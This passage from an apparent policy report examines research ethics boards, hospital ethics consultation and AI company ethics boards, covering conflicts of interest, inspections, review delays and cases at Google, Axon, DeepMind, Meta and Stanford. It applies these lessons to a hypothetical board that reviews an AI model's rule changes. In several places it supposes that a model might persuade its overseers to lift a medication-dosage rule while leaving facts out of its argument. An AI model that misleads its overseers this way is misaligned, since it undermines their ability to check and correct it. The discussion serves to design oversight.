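An AI company that paid a board for each decision would create the same incentive, though this is an inference. In the dosage case, the team that wants the rule lifted should not be able to choose the board or decide whether to renew its contract. Paying the board a fixed sum for several years would help, but the board would still have a reason to please whoever decides on the renewal.

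### Employment by the same institution

Most members of a university's IRB are unpaid volunteers from its own staff. They don't depend on a sponsor's fee for the review, but they work for an institution that wants the research to go ahead.

Jonathan Green, who directs the NIH office that oversees research on human subjects, thinks these incentives threaten ethical research. He argued this in a personal capacity in *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research?* (2023), which he wrote with Stephen Rosenfeld, a former chief executive of Western. Researchers and institutions want a quick review with little paperwork. If they don't get one, the institution can cut the board's resources, and researchers can complain to its leaders or take their grants elsewhere. Study participants would benefit from a slower, more careful review, but most don't know the board exists.

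The Common Rule keeps members with a personal conflict out of a decision, but it does not require boards to manage conflicts that arise from the institution's own business. Some do so anyway. GAO interviewed 11 IRBs, five of which belonged to a university, hospital or other institution. Four of those five barred people responsible for bringing in research money from sitting on the board. This removes the most obvious source of pressure, though the remaining members still work for an institution that needs the money.

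Green and Rosenfeld want IRBs to be government-funded non-profits that no research institution controls. This would end the boards' dependence on clients and employers, but every board would then depend on a government budget. The recent history of the federal office that oversees IRBs shows how quickly a government can cut such a budget.

Hospital ethicists face similar pressures, although this is an inference from who employs them, not a finding about how they behave. Suppose the bus driver's son threatens to sue if the doctors turn off the ventilator. The hospital's lawyers might prefer to continue treatment, even if the father would have refused it. An ethicist whose contract comes up for renewal each year can feel pressure to agree without being threatened, because she knows that the people who renew it would rather avoid a lawsuit.

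The VA tells its consultants to pass legal questions to lawyers, which helps separate what is lawful from what is right. But a consultant and a lawyer in the same hospital may still answer to the same managers. The consultant could give unwelcome advice more easily if she had a secure post or a manager outside the hospital. The problem is more serious in Texas, because a hospital-appointed committee can give legal protection to the hospital's own doctors.

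A reviewer on an AI company's staff would be in much the same position, and in a worse one if the company paid her partly in shares. Some independent IRBs forbid their members to own shares in the company that runs the board, and an AI company could copy that rule for its reviewers.

### Members' own ties

Board members can also have ties to the companies whose studies they judge. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed IRB members at academic institutions about these ties in 2005 and again for a paper published in 2015. According to GAO's summary of the later survey, 20% of the members who reported conflicts did not always disclose them to the board, 32% did not always leave the room when the board considered the study, and 25% voted on a study in which they had a conflict.

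Disclosure had improved since 2005, when 45% said they did not always disclose. But a quarter of conflicted members still voted, although the Common Rule forbids it. Both figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be higher.

Most boards rely on members to report their own conflicts. Nine of the 11 IRBs that GAO studied required members to disclose possible conflicts when they joined, and six had a process for updating those disclosures. Only one said it checked its doctors against Open Payments, a public register of what drug and device companies pay physicians. Any board could do the same to catch conflicts that members had forgotten or hidden.

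Green thinks that a member's shares in a sponsor are fairly easy to spot and manage, but that a member's relationship with a colleague whose study is under review is harder to detect. He advises members to be honest with themselves and withdraw if they cannot be fair. This is good advice, but it relies on the member whose judgement is in doubt to notice the problem.

Personal ties would probably cause a board for AI decisions more trouble than shareholdings, though this too is an inference. The people who understand a model well enough to question its developers may have worked with them or hope to. A reviewer in the dosage case might have no money at stake and still find it awkward to tell a former colleague that a chatbot had misled him.

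### Dependence on the applicant's information

Boards learn most of what they know about a study from the person who wants it approved. After approving it, they can check what they were told by visiting the research site.

Ten of GAO's 11 IRBs said they would arrange a visit if they had cause, such as a complaint. Four of the five affiliated boards also arranged routine visits, but only two of the six independent ones did. Two of the independent boards that made no routine visits said they expected the study's sponsor to watch the sites and report any problems. Such a board may depend on the same company for its income and for information about that company's failures.

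*Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, describes at least four of the six independent boards as failing to monitor research effectively. GAO did not draw that conclusion. It also found that the four affiliated boards made no routine visits when they reviewed research for other institutions, so distance from the research may explain the difference in monitoring better than profit does.

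Boards outside an institution also find it harder to hear from its research participants. One affiliated IRB surveyed participants in its own institution's studies about their experience, which gave it information that no researcher had filtered. It did not survey participants in the studies it reviewed for other institutions. Officials at three of the boards said such surveys are difficult when a board isn't part of the institution, because it doesn't have participants' contact details.

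Information helps only if the board acts on it. At a congressional hearing in 2008 about the antibiotic Ketek, the chief executive of the review board Copernicus admitted that it had received 83 notices of protocol violations and had not told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She said the number had not alarmed the company at the time.

Reviewers of a decision made after AI persuasion would be in a weaker position than an IRB, although this is an inference. The nurse with the morphine study knows what she left out of her protocol, but the team in the dosage case may not know what the model left out of its argument. The team could therefore answer every question honestly and still mislead the board. The reviewers would need to read the carers' questions to the model themselves and find their own pharmacist.

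### Do commercial boards make worse decisions?

Independent boards have no stake in a university's grants or patents. Experts told GAO that these boards meet more often than affiliated ones and can pay their members, recruit from a wider pool and hire more staff. One expert said that people trust the reviews of boards with private equity backing because their staff are well trained. A board that reviews hundreds of drug trials might also recognise a danger that volunteer reviewers at a small hospital have never seen.

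Most of the 11 experts GAO consulted worried that a focus on profit or speed had made boards with private equity backing less attentive to harm. Three thought for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study to satisfy a client. These are opinions, and GAO did not test them by comparing these boards' decisions with those of other boards. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that the report had not fully validated the requesting senators' scepticism about private investment. That seems fair, but the report didn't refute their suspicions either.

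FDA inspections offer only a weak comparison between independent boards and boards overall, partly because they mostly measure compliance. Between 2010 and 2021, 7% of inspections of independent boards found problems serious enough for official action, against 4% of all inspections. But in a later GAO update, the FDA says that independent boards made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection in the years examined. If that was also true from 2010 to 2021, the 7% would be no more than five or six inspections.

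Former employees have described pressure inside the companies. Three people who had worked at Advarra told the Times that it set quotas for processing consent forms, which Advarra denies. John Ennever, a former vice president of Western, said that after a private equity firm bought the company in 2012, it laid off 30% of the workforce and replaced outside panel members with employees. He thinks such cuts make reviews less rigorous. These accounts deserve some weight because the speakers saw the work, but people who leave a company unhappily may not describe it fairly. None of these former employees compared their company's decisions with a university's.

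The Times also describes a drug trial that Advarra approved. The trial's protocol kept 274 volunteers from learning that genetic tests had shown they were at higher risk of brain injury from the drug. Two high-risk volunteers died. Advarra says that ethics panels outside the United States approved the same protocol. If so, the case may be better evidence about ethics boards in general than about commercial ones.

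There are good reasons to worry about commercial boards, but this evidence doesn't show that they make worse decisions than university boards. GAO's undercover test and Shah and colleagues' survey of chairs don't settle the question either. A better test would send the same flawed protocols to both kinds of board, without telling either that it was a test.

### Who inspects the boards?

The FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) oversee about 2,300 IRBs in the United States. OHRP told the Government Accountability Office that it aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, including those that followed a complaint or an earlier problem. Both agencies were doing far fewer inspections by the end of that period.

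| Fiscal year | FDA inspections | OHRP inspections | OHRP inspections that were routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 195 | 15 | 3 |
| 2016 | 140 | 12 | 4 |
| 2018 | 141 | 1 | 1 |
| 2019 | 100 | 3 | 1 |
| 2020 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| 2021 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The FDA blames pandemic travel restrictions for its low totals in 2020 and 2021. OHRP completed only one routine inspection a year in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. At that rate, a board could expect to wait about two thousand years for a routine inspection. OHRP says that its inspections are more thorough than the FDA's, because its staff examine an institution's whole system for protecting participants and sit in on a board meeting.

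For a long time OHRP also paid little attention to the independent boards. Its officials considered their authority over these boards unclear until a revision of the Common Rule clarified it in 2018. OHRP completed its first routine inspection of an independent board in 2022 and found that the board had broken the rules.

Serious consequences were rare for any kind of board. Over the 12 years, the FDA made eight IRBs restrict or stop some of their work, such as approving new studies. OHRP imposed no restrictions on any board or institution.

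One difficult case could take up much of OHRP's capacity. In 2021 the office learned that a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. Its investigators then found failures in how the institute's ethics board reviewed research, according to a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Lisa Buchanan, who led OHRP's compliance division, estimated that the investigation took 60 to 70% of the division's time.

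The inspectors depend on others too. OHRP is part of HHS, which also funds much of the research under review. In 2017, HHS's inspector general found that OHRP appeared to work independently of the funding agencies and the institutions, but recommended changes to strengthen its position, including that HHS consider giving OHRP a separate line in the president's budget request. GAO later found that OHRP's budget had stayed nearly flat for eight years.

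### After the 2025 cuts

In spring 2025 the Trump administration cut OHRP to about 10 people, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen, which puts full staffing at about 40. The cut removed roughly half the staff, because OHRP already had only about 21 people when GAO examined it. OHRP told GAO that an inspection took a team of 8 to 10, which would be nearly all the remaining staff.

HHS also dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, after six months in the post. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that she had arranged for the VA to pay for a new staff member to study parts of the revised Common Rule.

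The same cuts ended SACHRP, the volunteer committee that had advised HHS on how to measure IRBs' effectiveness. SACHRP's recent work included guidance on using AI in human subjects research, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Most members of a successor, the National Committee for Human Research Protections, previously served on SACHRP, according to JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP*. The new committee's first project concerns the oversight of minimal-risk research outside the Common Rule.

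HHS disputes that the cuts have weakened oversight. Puresource News, an unsigned news-summary site, quotes a spokeswoman saying that OHRP "remains fully engaged and capable". An HHS web page that staff reviewed in June 2026 lists routine evaluations among the compliance division's tasks, though the page also still has a menu entry for SACHRP. But HHS told GAO in December 2025 that the loss of OHRP staff would affect progress on assessing whether the office inspects enough boards.

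The FDA may be better placed to inspect boards, since a 2022 law clarified its power to do so. But its workforce fell by about 21% between 2024 and December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked*. That figure covers the whole agency, so the decline among staff who inspect IRBs may have been larger or smaller.

Neither office would inspect a board that reviewed changes to an AI model's rules, because such changes are not research on human subjects or tests of a drug or device. The board would need a separate inspector. OHRP's experience suggests that neither the company nor any official who would prefer fewer inspections should control the inspector's budget.

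## How long does review take, and what does delay cost?

Suppose the nurse has the idea for her morphine study in January and enrols the first family in September. The IRB may have had her application for only a few weeks of that time, though she will probably blame it for the delay. The rest could have gone on filling in forms, waiting for other hospital offices and training staff, and a faster IRB would not have shortened any of that.

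### Where the days go

*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval in the Implementation of an Improvement* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) reports how long each stage took at 14 US hospitals that joined the same low-risk study, in which nurses noted on pocket cards what went wrong during their shifts. The coordinating team in San Antonio sent every hospital an application template, along with a protocol and consent form that its own board had already approved. Local researchers still took an average of 45.1 working days to apply. The boards took 14 days to approve the study, and the hospitals took another 29.9 to start it. Board review therefore took about a sixth of the total time.

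This was an easy case for the boards, since 12 of the 14 hospitals got approval through expedited review and no board asked for revisions. The review system may also account for some of the 45 days, since Patel and colleagues suspect that researchers struggled with unclear definitions and conflicting interpretations of the regulations. But two hospitals delayed the application for other priorities, such as accreditation visits, and without those hospitals the average was 33 days.

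Clinical trials spend longer under review. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 trials of drugs and medical devices at five University of California campuses. For trials at more than one site, a median of 24 days passed before staff sent the application to the committee, the committee took a median of 33 days to approve it, and the whole process took a median of 63 days.

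Other offices caused much of the delay. A trial may also need a biosafety review, for example, or a check on which costs the hospital can bill to Medicare. At three of the campuses, 15% of trials needed at least three of these extra reviews, and the median approval time was 58 days. At the other two, half the trials needed at least three, and the median was 85 days, although all five campuses worked under the same university policies.

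Review time also depended on which committee got the trial. Three of the 15 committees handled 30% of the studies but produced 82% of the exceptionally slow committee reviews. Their median review time was 57 days, twice the 28.5 days of the other 12.

The true times were probably longer, because Caligiuri and colleagues included only trials that were both submitted and approved in 2014. They also report that the median fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third, which they attribute to monthly feedback given to the boards. But the median would probably have fallen even if the boards had not improved, because a trial submitted in January could take almost a year and still be included, while one submitted in September had to be approved within four months.

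Fontanesi, Magit and colleagues (2018), in *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board*, found that extra reviews at the San Diego campus added a median of 36 days between the IRB's approval and the release of the consent form. Researchers tended to blame the IRB for this delay because the form was the last thing they were waiting for.

Studies that only observed people or used old records took longer to approve than trials that tested treatments, spending a median of 104 days with the committee. Many researchers had misunderstood what paperwork such studies need, and 63% of the applications wrongly described the study as a clinical trial. One slow committee had been repeating the scientific review of commercial trials, although the FDA had already examined them and nobody could change their protocols. It became as fast as the others after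 its chair received training and figures on the committee's performance.

Kästner and colleagues waited a median of 38.5 days for a final answer from their German and Austrian boards. The fastest answer came the same day, and the slowest took 130 days according to their results or 139 according to their conclusion. These times include the wait for the next board meeting. If a board meets once a month and applications arrive at random, the average application waits about 15 days before members discuss it.

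These are all counts of days on a calendar, so they don't show how long anyone spent thinking about a study.

### What review costs

The boards are fairly expensive, though the available figures are two decades old. Bioethics Today's *Jeremy Sugarman* summarises a 2005 study of major medical centres, whose IRBs had a median operating cost of $741,920. A review cost about $400 at busy centres and $600 at quieter ones.

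Review costs add up quickly when every hospital reviews the same study. Kästner and colleagues mention Green and colleagues' observational study of diabetes and blood pressure care, which involved 43 VA medical centres. At $400 to $600 each, 43 separate reviews would cost roughly $17,000 to $26,000, not counting the hours researchers spend on the applications.

Some of this money and time goes toward protecting participants. If the IRB takes 60 days over the morphine study but makes the nurse add a phone call the next morning, the delay may be worth it. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, therefore counted time or money spent on review as a burden only if it did nothing for the people in the study. They reviewed 52 studies and concluded that IRBs do impose such burdens, but that the evidence was too limited to show how large they are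 or to guide reform. The one exception was research at several centres, where they concluded that review by several local boards is likely to be burdensome.

Adding another reviewer can also make more work for the first one. Seven US research institutions introduced or changed committees that check a study's scientific quality, partly to improve applications. *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* reports that the median IRB review then lengthened from 24 to 30 days, and that researchers had to resubmit a larger share of protocols to the IRB. Other changes at the same time may explain these results, but an AI company shouldn't assume that an extra technical check would reduce its ethics board's work.

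### One board instead of many

If 20 hospitals join a trial, 20 boards may read the same protocol, and their conflicting requests for changes create more work. Under the single-IRB requirement, one board reviews the study and the other institutions sign agreements to rely on its decision. According to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, both the NIH policy and the Common Rule's version aim to remove duplicate reviews without weakening protections for participants.

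Using one board saves the most time when a trial cannot begin until every hospital has approval, because the trial must otherwise wait for the slowest board. In Kästner and colleagues' study, half of the answers arrived within 38.5 days, but the slowest took more than four months. One board of average speed would therefore save such a trial about three months. A trial that can enrol patients wherever it already has approval would gain much less.

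Hospitals have to trust the chosen board, and many are reluctant to. Patel and colleagues strongly encouraged all 14 of their hospitals to rely on the San Antonio board, but only one did.

In one European study, approval took longer where local boards repeated the central board's work. The study, which only observed patients with brain injuries, needed approval in many countries, and *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports a median wait of 114 days. One British centre waited 535 days. Central approval took a median of 138 days, compared with 50 for local approval. Even where one central approval covered the whole country, the median was 98 days, and where other centres then needed their own extensive local review, it was 189. The boards worked under different national laws, so duplication does not explain the whole gap.

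The results in American reports since 2020 are mostly disappointing. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*, about a national network that supports clinical trials, describes research teams that were unprepared for the new system and confused about its purpose, though coordinating teams improved after going through the process once. The paper also criticises the neglect of single-board review's real costs and the habit of judging it only by its efficiency.

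NIH accepted that the central board for StrokeNet, its network for stroke trials, would cost more to run than an IRB's normal budget covers, according to *Ten years of Central IRB review for an NIH-funded large clinical trial*. The board has to coordinate with many hospitals as well as review the protocol. It also agreed on a formal procedure with the separate committee that monitors patients' safety during the trials, so that the two would not give conflicting orders. This coordination may be worth paying for, but it makes review more expensive, at least for the board in charge.

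Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, quotes research that found the requirement had often "shifted or even increased burden rather than reduced it". Joshua Pearce, an engineer at Western University in Ontario, criticizes the whole review system and chooses evidence that supports his view. But the network reports support the same finding. A plausible explanation is that somebody still has to check each hospital's staff, state law and consent form, and two institutions now have to agree on who does it.

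The requirement does not yet cover privately funded trials that only the FDA regulates. The FDA's current rule, *Cooperative research* (1981) in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows hospitals to share a review but does not require it. In *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), the FDA proposed requiring a single IRB for the US part of multi-site studies, with some exceptions. According to Ropes & Gray, this was still a proposal in July 2026, although HHS had said in June that the FDA would continue pursuing it. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that making such a rule can take more than a year.

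HHS wants faster trials partly because it fears losing them to other countries. Ropes & Gray quotes HHS's claim that Australian trials begin fewer than 70 days after researchers submit the final protocol.

### Does delay cost lives?

If a treatment works, people who could have survived die while they wait for researchers to test it. Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer, calls this the greatest error of the IRB system. He and his co-author Schneider proposed a way to estimate the number of deaths. The basic calculation is:

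lives lost = lives the treatment saves each year × years of delay that review causes

If a treatment would save 2,000 lives a year, and review delays its trial and therefore its adoption by three months, 500 people die who would have lived. Few trials lead to anything so valuable. If this one had only a one in five chance of success when the board received it, the expected loss from the delay was 100 lives, still far more than most trials could plausibly kill.

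Whitney writes that he and Schneider confirmed an estimate by Collins and colleagues that consent-related delays in heart attack research in the 1980s caused thousands of deaths. He similarly argues that while SUPPORT, a trial in newborn babies, was delayed, doctors knew less about how to save infants from respiratory failure, blindness and death.

The heart attack estimate covers deaths attributed to consent requirements, so more frequent board meetings would not have prevented them. Whitney's other example, a programme to reduce infections in intensive care, is similar. Patel and colleagues recount that the Johns Hopkins IRB had exempted the programme from further review, but the federal office, OHRP, later insisted on full review and patients' consent. The argument that review leads to deaths may therefore be stronger against some of the rules than against the committees that apply them.

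*Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, an Australian reply to the argument that delays in ethics review kill people, calls Whitney and Schneider's version the most sophisticated but asks how much the argument depends on the length of review. In New South Wales in 2012, applications typically spent 77 days in review, 45 with the committee and 32 with the researchers, who were presumably making changes. Even the 45 days may not have delayed a trial, because researchers can negotiate contracts and order supplies while they wait, and review delays the start only if everything else is ready first.

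The choice of number makes a large difference for the imaginary treatment that saves 2,000 lives a year:

| What counts as delay caused by review | Days | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole review | 77 | 422 |
| Only the time with the committee | 45 | 247 |
| Only the days after everything else was ready, if that took 67 days | 10 | 55 |

Whitney could fairly answer that 55 lives is a lot for one trial. He could add that review also discourages some researchers from starting, an effect that can't be measured in days.

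The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a review of a later book by Whitney, estimates that the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. The first number is close to a guess, since nobody has measured how many deaths boards prevent, and it probably doesn't count deaths avoided because researchers never dared to propose dangerous studies. The second relies on the same uncertain assumptions about delay. But even if the second number were ten times too high, it would still be in the thousands, so defenders of IRBs need evidence that the boards save a comparable number of people, and they don't have it.

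The debate continues. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, Pearce's original article, argues that dying patients should have much more say over whether they join risky research. By Pearce's account, Min-Fu Tsan, co-author of the study of harms at VA research facilities, objected that Pearce had no data showing that IRB review delays trials, and that the single-IRB requirement had already dealt with delays from multiple boards. Pearce rejects both objections.

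Two of the figures Pearce offers in reply are weaker evidence than he thinks. In one large study, central IRB approval came a median of 216 days after the kickoff call, but that period presumably includes writing the application. In a stroke trial, sites opened a median of 784 days after the first submission to a regulator, but an IRB is only one of the bodies involved. Pearce's best evidence is the "Real-Time IRB" project, which cut turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. If the applications before and after were similar, most of the original wait was avoidable, and Tsan's first objection fails.

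An AI company could estimate the harm from its own delays more easily than Whitney could, though this is a guess, since no such board exists. In the dosage case, it could count from its records how many carers the model had turned away each week. But turning them away is harmful only if the model's argument for answering them is sound, which the reviewers are still trying to find out. If half the proposed changes are bad, delaying them all by a week also postpones a good deal of harm.

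### How fast can a committee be?

Hospital ethics consultants can respond within a day. *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults* (Mahadevan, Azizi and colleagues, 2024) covers 236 patients at the University of California, Irvine, between 2017 and 2021. The researchers report that the ethics team met the doctors within 24 hours of the request in most cases and could take urgent cases at night or on weekends, but they did not publish response times for individual cases.

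Mahadevan and colleagues found that patients had been in hospital for a median of 8.5 days before their first consultation. Some of that time was harmless, because a dispute may not arise until the second week. But the median was 20 days for Spanish-speaking patients and seven for English speakers, and they suggest that language barriers may have contributed. Even a service that responds within a day is little help to a family if nobody requests a consultation for three weeks.

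The Irvine team also saved time by meeting patients only as needed, whereas the VA's method calls for a consultant to visit even patients who cannot respond. In an urgent case, the consultant might hear the doctors' account of the bus driver and never meet his daughter.

Pearce says that research boards typically meet monthly to review higher-risk studies, and that many met more often during the COVID-19 pandemic. Meeting weekly would cut the average wait for a meeting from about 15 days to three or four without shortening the discussion. But it would take more of the members' time, and most members at universities are unpaid. If they have no more time, they must read each protocol less carefully or leave studies of diseases other than COVID-19 waiting.

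Pearce also cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, as proof that skipping bureaucratic steps can save time without compromising safety. The programme involved much more than ethics review, so it is weak evidence of how much scrutiny a board can safely skip.

An AI company could copy the harmless ways of saving time by keeping reviewers on call, running its technical and legal checks at the same time as the ethics review, and returning incomplete applications on the first day. Gathering evidence is harder to speed up. In the dosage case, somebody would still have to find out how often tired carers misread a decimal point, which could take weeks however often the board met.

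## What happened when AI developers and universities set up similar boards?

Several technology companies and at least one university have set up boards to review the ethics of their AI work. These boards show what happens when an AI developer has to answer to a committee, although they weren't designed to check decisions made after AI persuasion.

| Board | Who appointed it | What it reviewed | Did its verdict bind? | What happened |
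|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council, 2019 | Google | Questions that Google planned to raise | No | Google closed it after nine days |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Plans on which Axon had promised to consult it | No | Nine of its 12 members resigned in 2022 |
| DeepMind's review committee | DeepMind | Projects, papers and collaborations | Unclear | It endorsed the release of AlphaFold |
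| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees chosen by Meta | Selected appeals from users | Yes for individual posts, no for rules | It is still working, and criticised Meta in October 2026 |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Stanford faculty | AI projects that a university funder wanted to support | No, but researchers got no money until they finished the review | It eventually supported all 41 projects |

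### Advice that a company could ignore

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) described it as an independent body that would review the company's AI practices. Google's own announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), was vaguer, promising "diverse perspectives to inform our work" on problems such as facial recognition. Google picked the eight members, who included a philosopher, a behavioural economist, the head of a drone company and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were supposed to meet four times that year.

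Within a week, one person had declined the invitation and Google staff had petitioned against another, according to Time's *Google AI ethics council scrapped*. Google closed the council on 4 April, saying that it could not function as intended "in the current environment". The collapse suggests that a company that picks every board member itself may struggle to convince even its own staff that the board is fit to judge. It is poor evidence about whether outside advice improves decisions, because the council had hardly any time to give advice.

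The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted for years and had some influence. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members said, for example, that Axon had kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media websites.

In spring 2022, Axon's board considered a small trial in which police would use Taser-armed drones only when they might otherwise fire a gun. Members voted 8 to 4 against it. They knew the company might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls that a responsible trial would need.

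A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much bigger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to constant camera surveillance. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, said in The Markup's *Axon's ethics board resigned over Taser-armed drones* (2023) that he had begged the chief executive to consult the board before going public, as its operating principles required.

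Nine members of Axon's board resigned on 6 June 2022. *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) reported the same day that Axon was halting the project. The public resignations, perhaps with help from other critics, apparently stopped the company after the board's vote had failed to. But members can resign only once, and afterwards they can't review the company's next plan. By September 2023, The Markup reported, Axon had bought a maker of military drones.

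Of these cases, the drone plan most resembles a decision made after AI persuasion, although no AI system argued for it. The members who resigned wrote that they too felt a "desperate need" to do something about mass shootings. If Axon's leaders felt the same, they may have thought that consulting the board would waste time while children were in danger. The team in the dosage case could easily think the same about patients in pain. Overseers are therefore most likely to break a promise to consult a board when they are most convinced, so a company would do better to make rule changes technically impossible to release without the board's approval.

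Axon has also returned to facial recognition. In December 2025 the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) announced a trial with Axon of the technology on body cameras. The cameras scan for about 7,000 people on police watch lists, according to *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by Ada Derana. Axon's chief executive says the technology is now significantly more accurate, and calls the trial "early-stage field research".

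He may be right, and a company shouldn't have to keep following old advice if the facts have changed. But Friedman wants Axon to publish its evaluations, because his board had concluded that the technology was too unreliable to justify its use. A model could likewise tell its overseers that an old objection to a rule change no longer applies. The reviewers who raised the objection, or their successors, should be able to check that claim.

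### Committees made up of staff

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had an internal Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks, according to *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022). Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers and security experts.

The committee's best-documented case is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. DeepMind wanted to know whether releasing it could help someone do harm, for example by making dangerous proteins. The company lacked expertise in many relevant areas, so it consulted more than 30 outside specialists in fields such as biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. They persuaded DeepMind that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm, and many argued for free and widespread access.

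DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions until the specialists explained why biologists needed those too, with clear labels. The committee then endorsed a set of releases, including free access to a database that grew to over 200 million predicted structures.

This account comes from DeepMind and describes a release it regards as a success. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues say reviewers regularly suggest changing or slowing down research, but they give no example of a project the committee stopped. They also don't say whether managers could overrule the committee.

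Staff committees also existed outside AI laboratories. Between July and September 2023, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science (*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2024). Eight of them, including everyone from the health sector and finance companies, worked at organisations with a board that reviewed algorithms.

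Five of the eight boards, all in health or finance, could stop an algorithm. Of these five, both finance boards needed a consensus, one health board needed a unanimous vote, another needed a majority, and at a third the co-chairs decided. The government board included people from industry and nonprofits but had no power over the decision. One health board reviewed algorithms only when developers asked, much as hospital ethics consultants wait for a request.

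One person in finance said low-risk approvals could be almost instant, while complex ones could take two weeks to a month. At one health organisation, full approval could take over a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

The boards' main difficulty was the tension between responsible AI and profit, which 13 of the 17 people mentioned. Three feared that an economic downturn would put internal governance at risk. Nobody could give a clear threshold for success. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, and one finance board went by the absence of public failures, which could also be due to luck. IRBs still have the same problem measuring success after half a century.

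Hadley and colleagues deliberately chose a varied group of people to interview, so their results cannot show how common such boards were. The interviews are also three years old, and some boards may have changed or closed since. But the study shows that an organisation can give an internal committee the power to say no, at least in industries that are used to regulation. No one in the study thought an IRB was enough by itself.

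### Binding rulings at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board started work in 2020. According to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, it selects cases from people's appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, and its ruling on each post is binding. It can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, but the company doesn't have to accept them.

In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician. The board found that the video contained hate speech against refugees. Meta had to take down the video, but it could decide whether to change the rules that had let it stay up.

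Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust. Meta appoints the trustees, who appoint the board's members. This separates the company from its reviewers more than paying a fee for each review would, though all the money still comes from Meta.

The board's success at changing rules is hard to judge. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counts 317 recommendations since 2021. It groups together the 74% that Meta has implemented, is still implementing or "reports as work it already does". This count is generous, because work Meta was already doing is not a change and work in progress may never be finished.

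Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025. In an appendix, Meta gives the current status of 89 of them:

| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |

Meta had completed half of the transparency recommendations but only 14% of the policy ones. These figures probably leave out many recommendations that Meta finished or rejected earlier, so they are not overall success rates. The policy recommendations may also be newer, which could explain part of the gap. Still, the gap fits what one would expect when a board can bind a company on individual cases but only advise it on rules.

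In June 2026 the Oversight Board said that a ban raised "serious questions" about due process in how Meta deactivates accounts (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). On 20 October its co-chairs issued a statement about Meta's handling of elections and of an Instagram account called "No Kings", the name of a protest movement against President Trump (Oversight Board, 2026). *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removal of content, while critics complained of suppression.

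The board has shown some independence by publicly criticising Meta, which funds it, although outsiders cannot know what other criticisms its members have kept to themselves.

If an AI company copied Meta's arrangement, its board could order the company to correct one answer to one carer in the dosage case, but could only recommend bringing back the rule. The board would need power over the team's decision to lift the rule, because that decision would affect thousands of answers.

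Appeals from users would still be useful because they bring in people the overseers never meet. But appeals come after the harm, and while a Facebook user usually notices when a post disappears, a patient who gets too much morphine may never learn that a chatbot suggested the dose.

### Stanford's hold on grant money

Most AI research at Stanford University never went to an IRB, because it studied algorithms rather than people. Even AI researchers who did study people often didn't report an ethics review. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to check papers from two major AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Only about a quarter of those that collected data from human participants reported independent ethical review. Some of the others may have had a review without mentioning it.

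Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the Ethics and Society Review, which Stanford created to consider risks to society that its IRB left out, including the long-range effects that IRBs are not supposed to consider under the Common Rule. A university institute that funds AI research doesn't release a grant until the researchers have completed the review.

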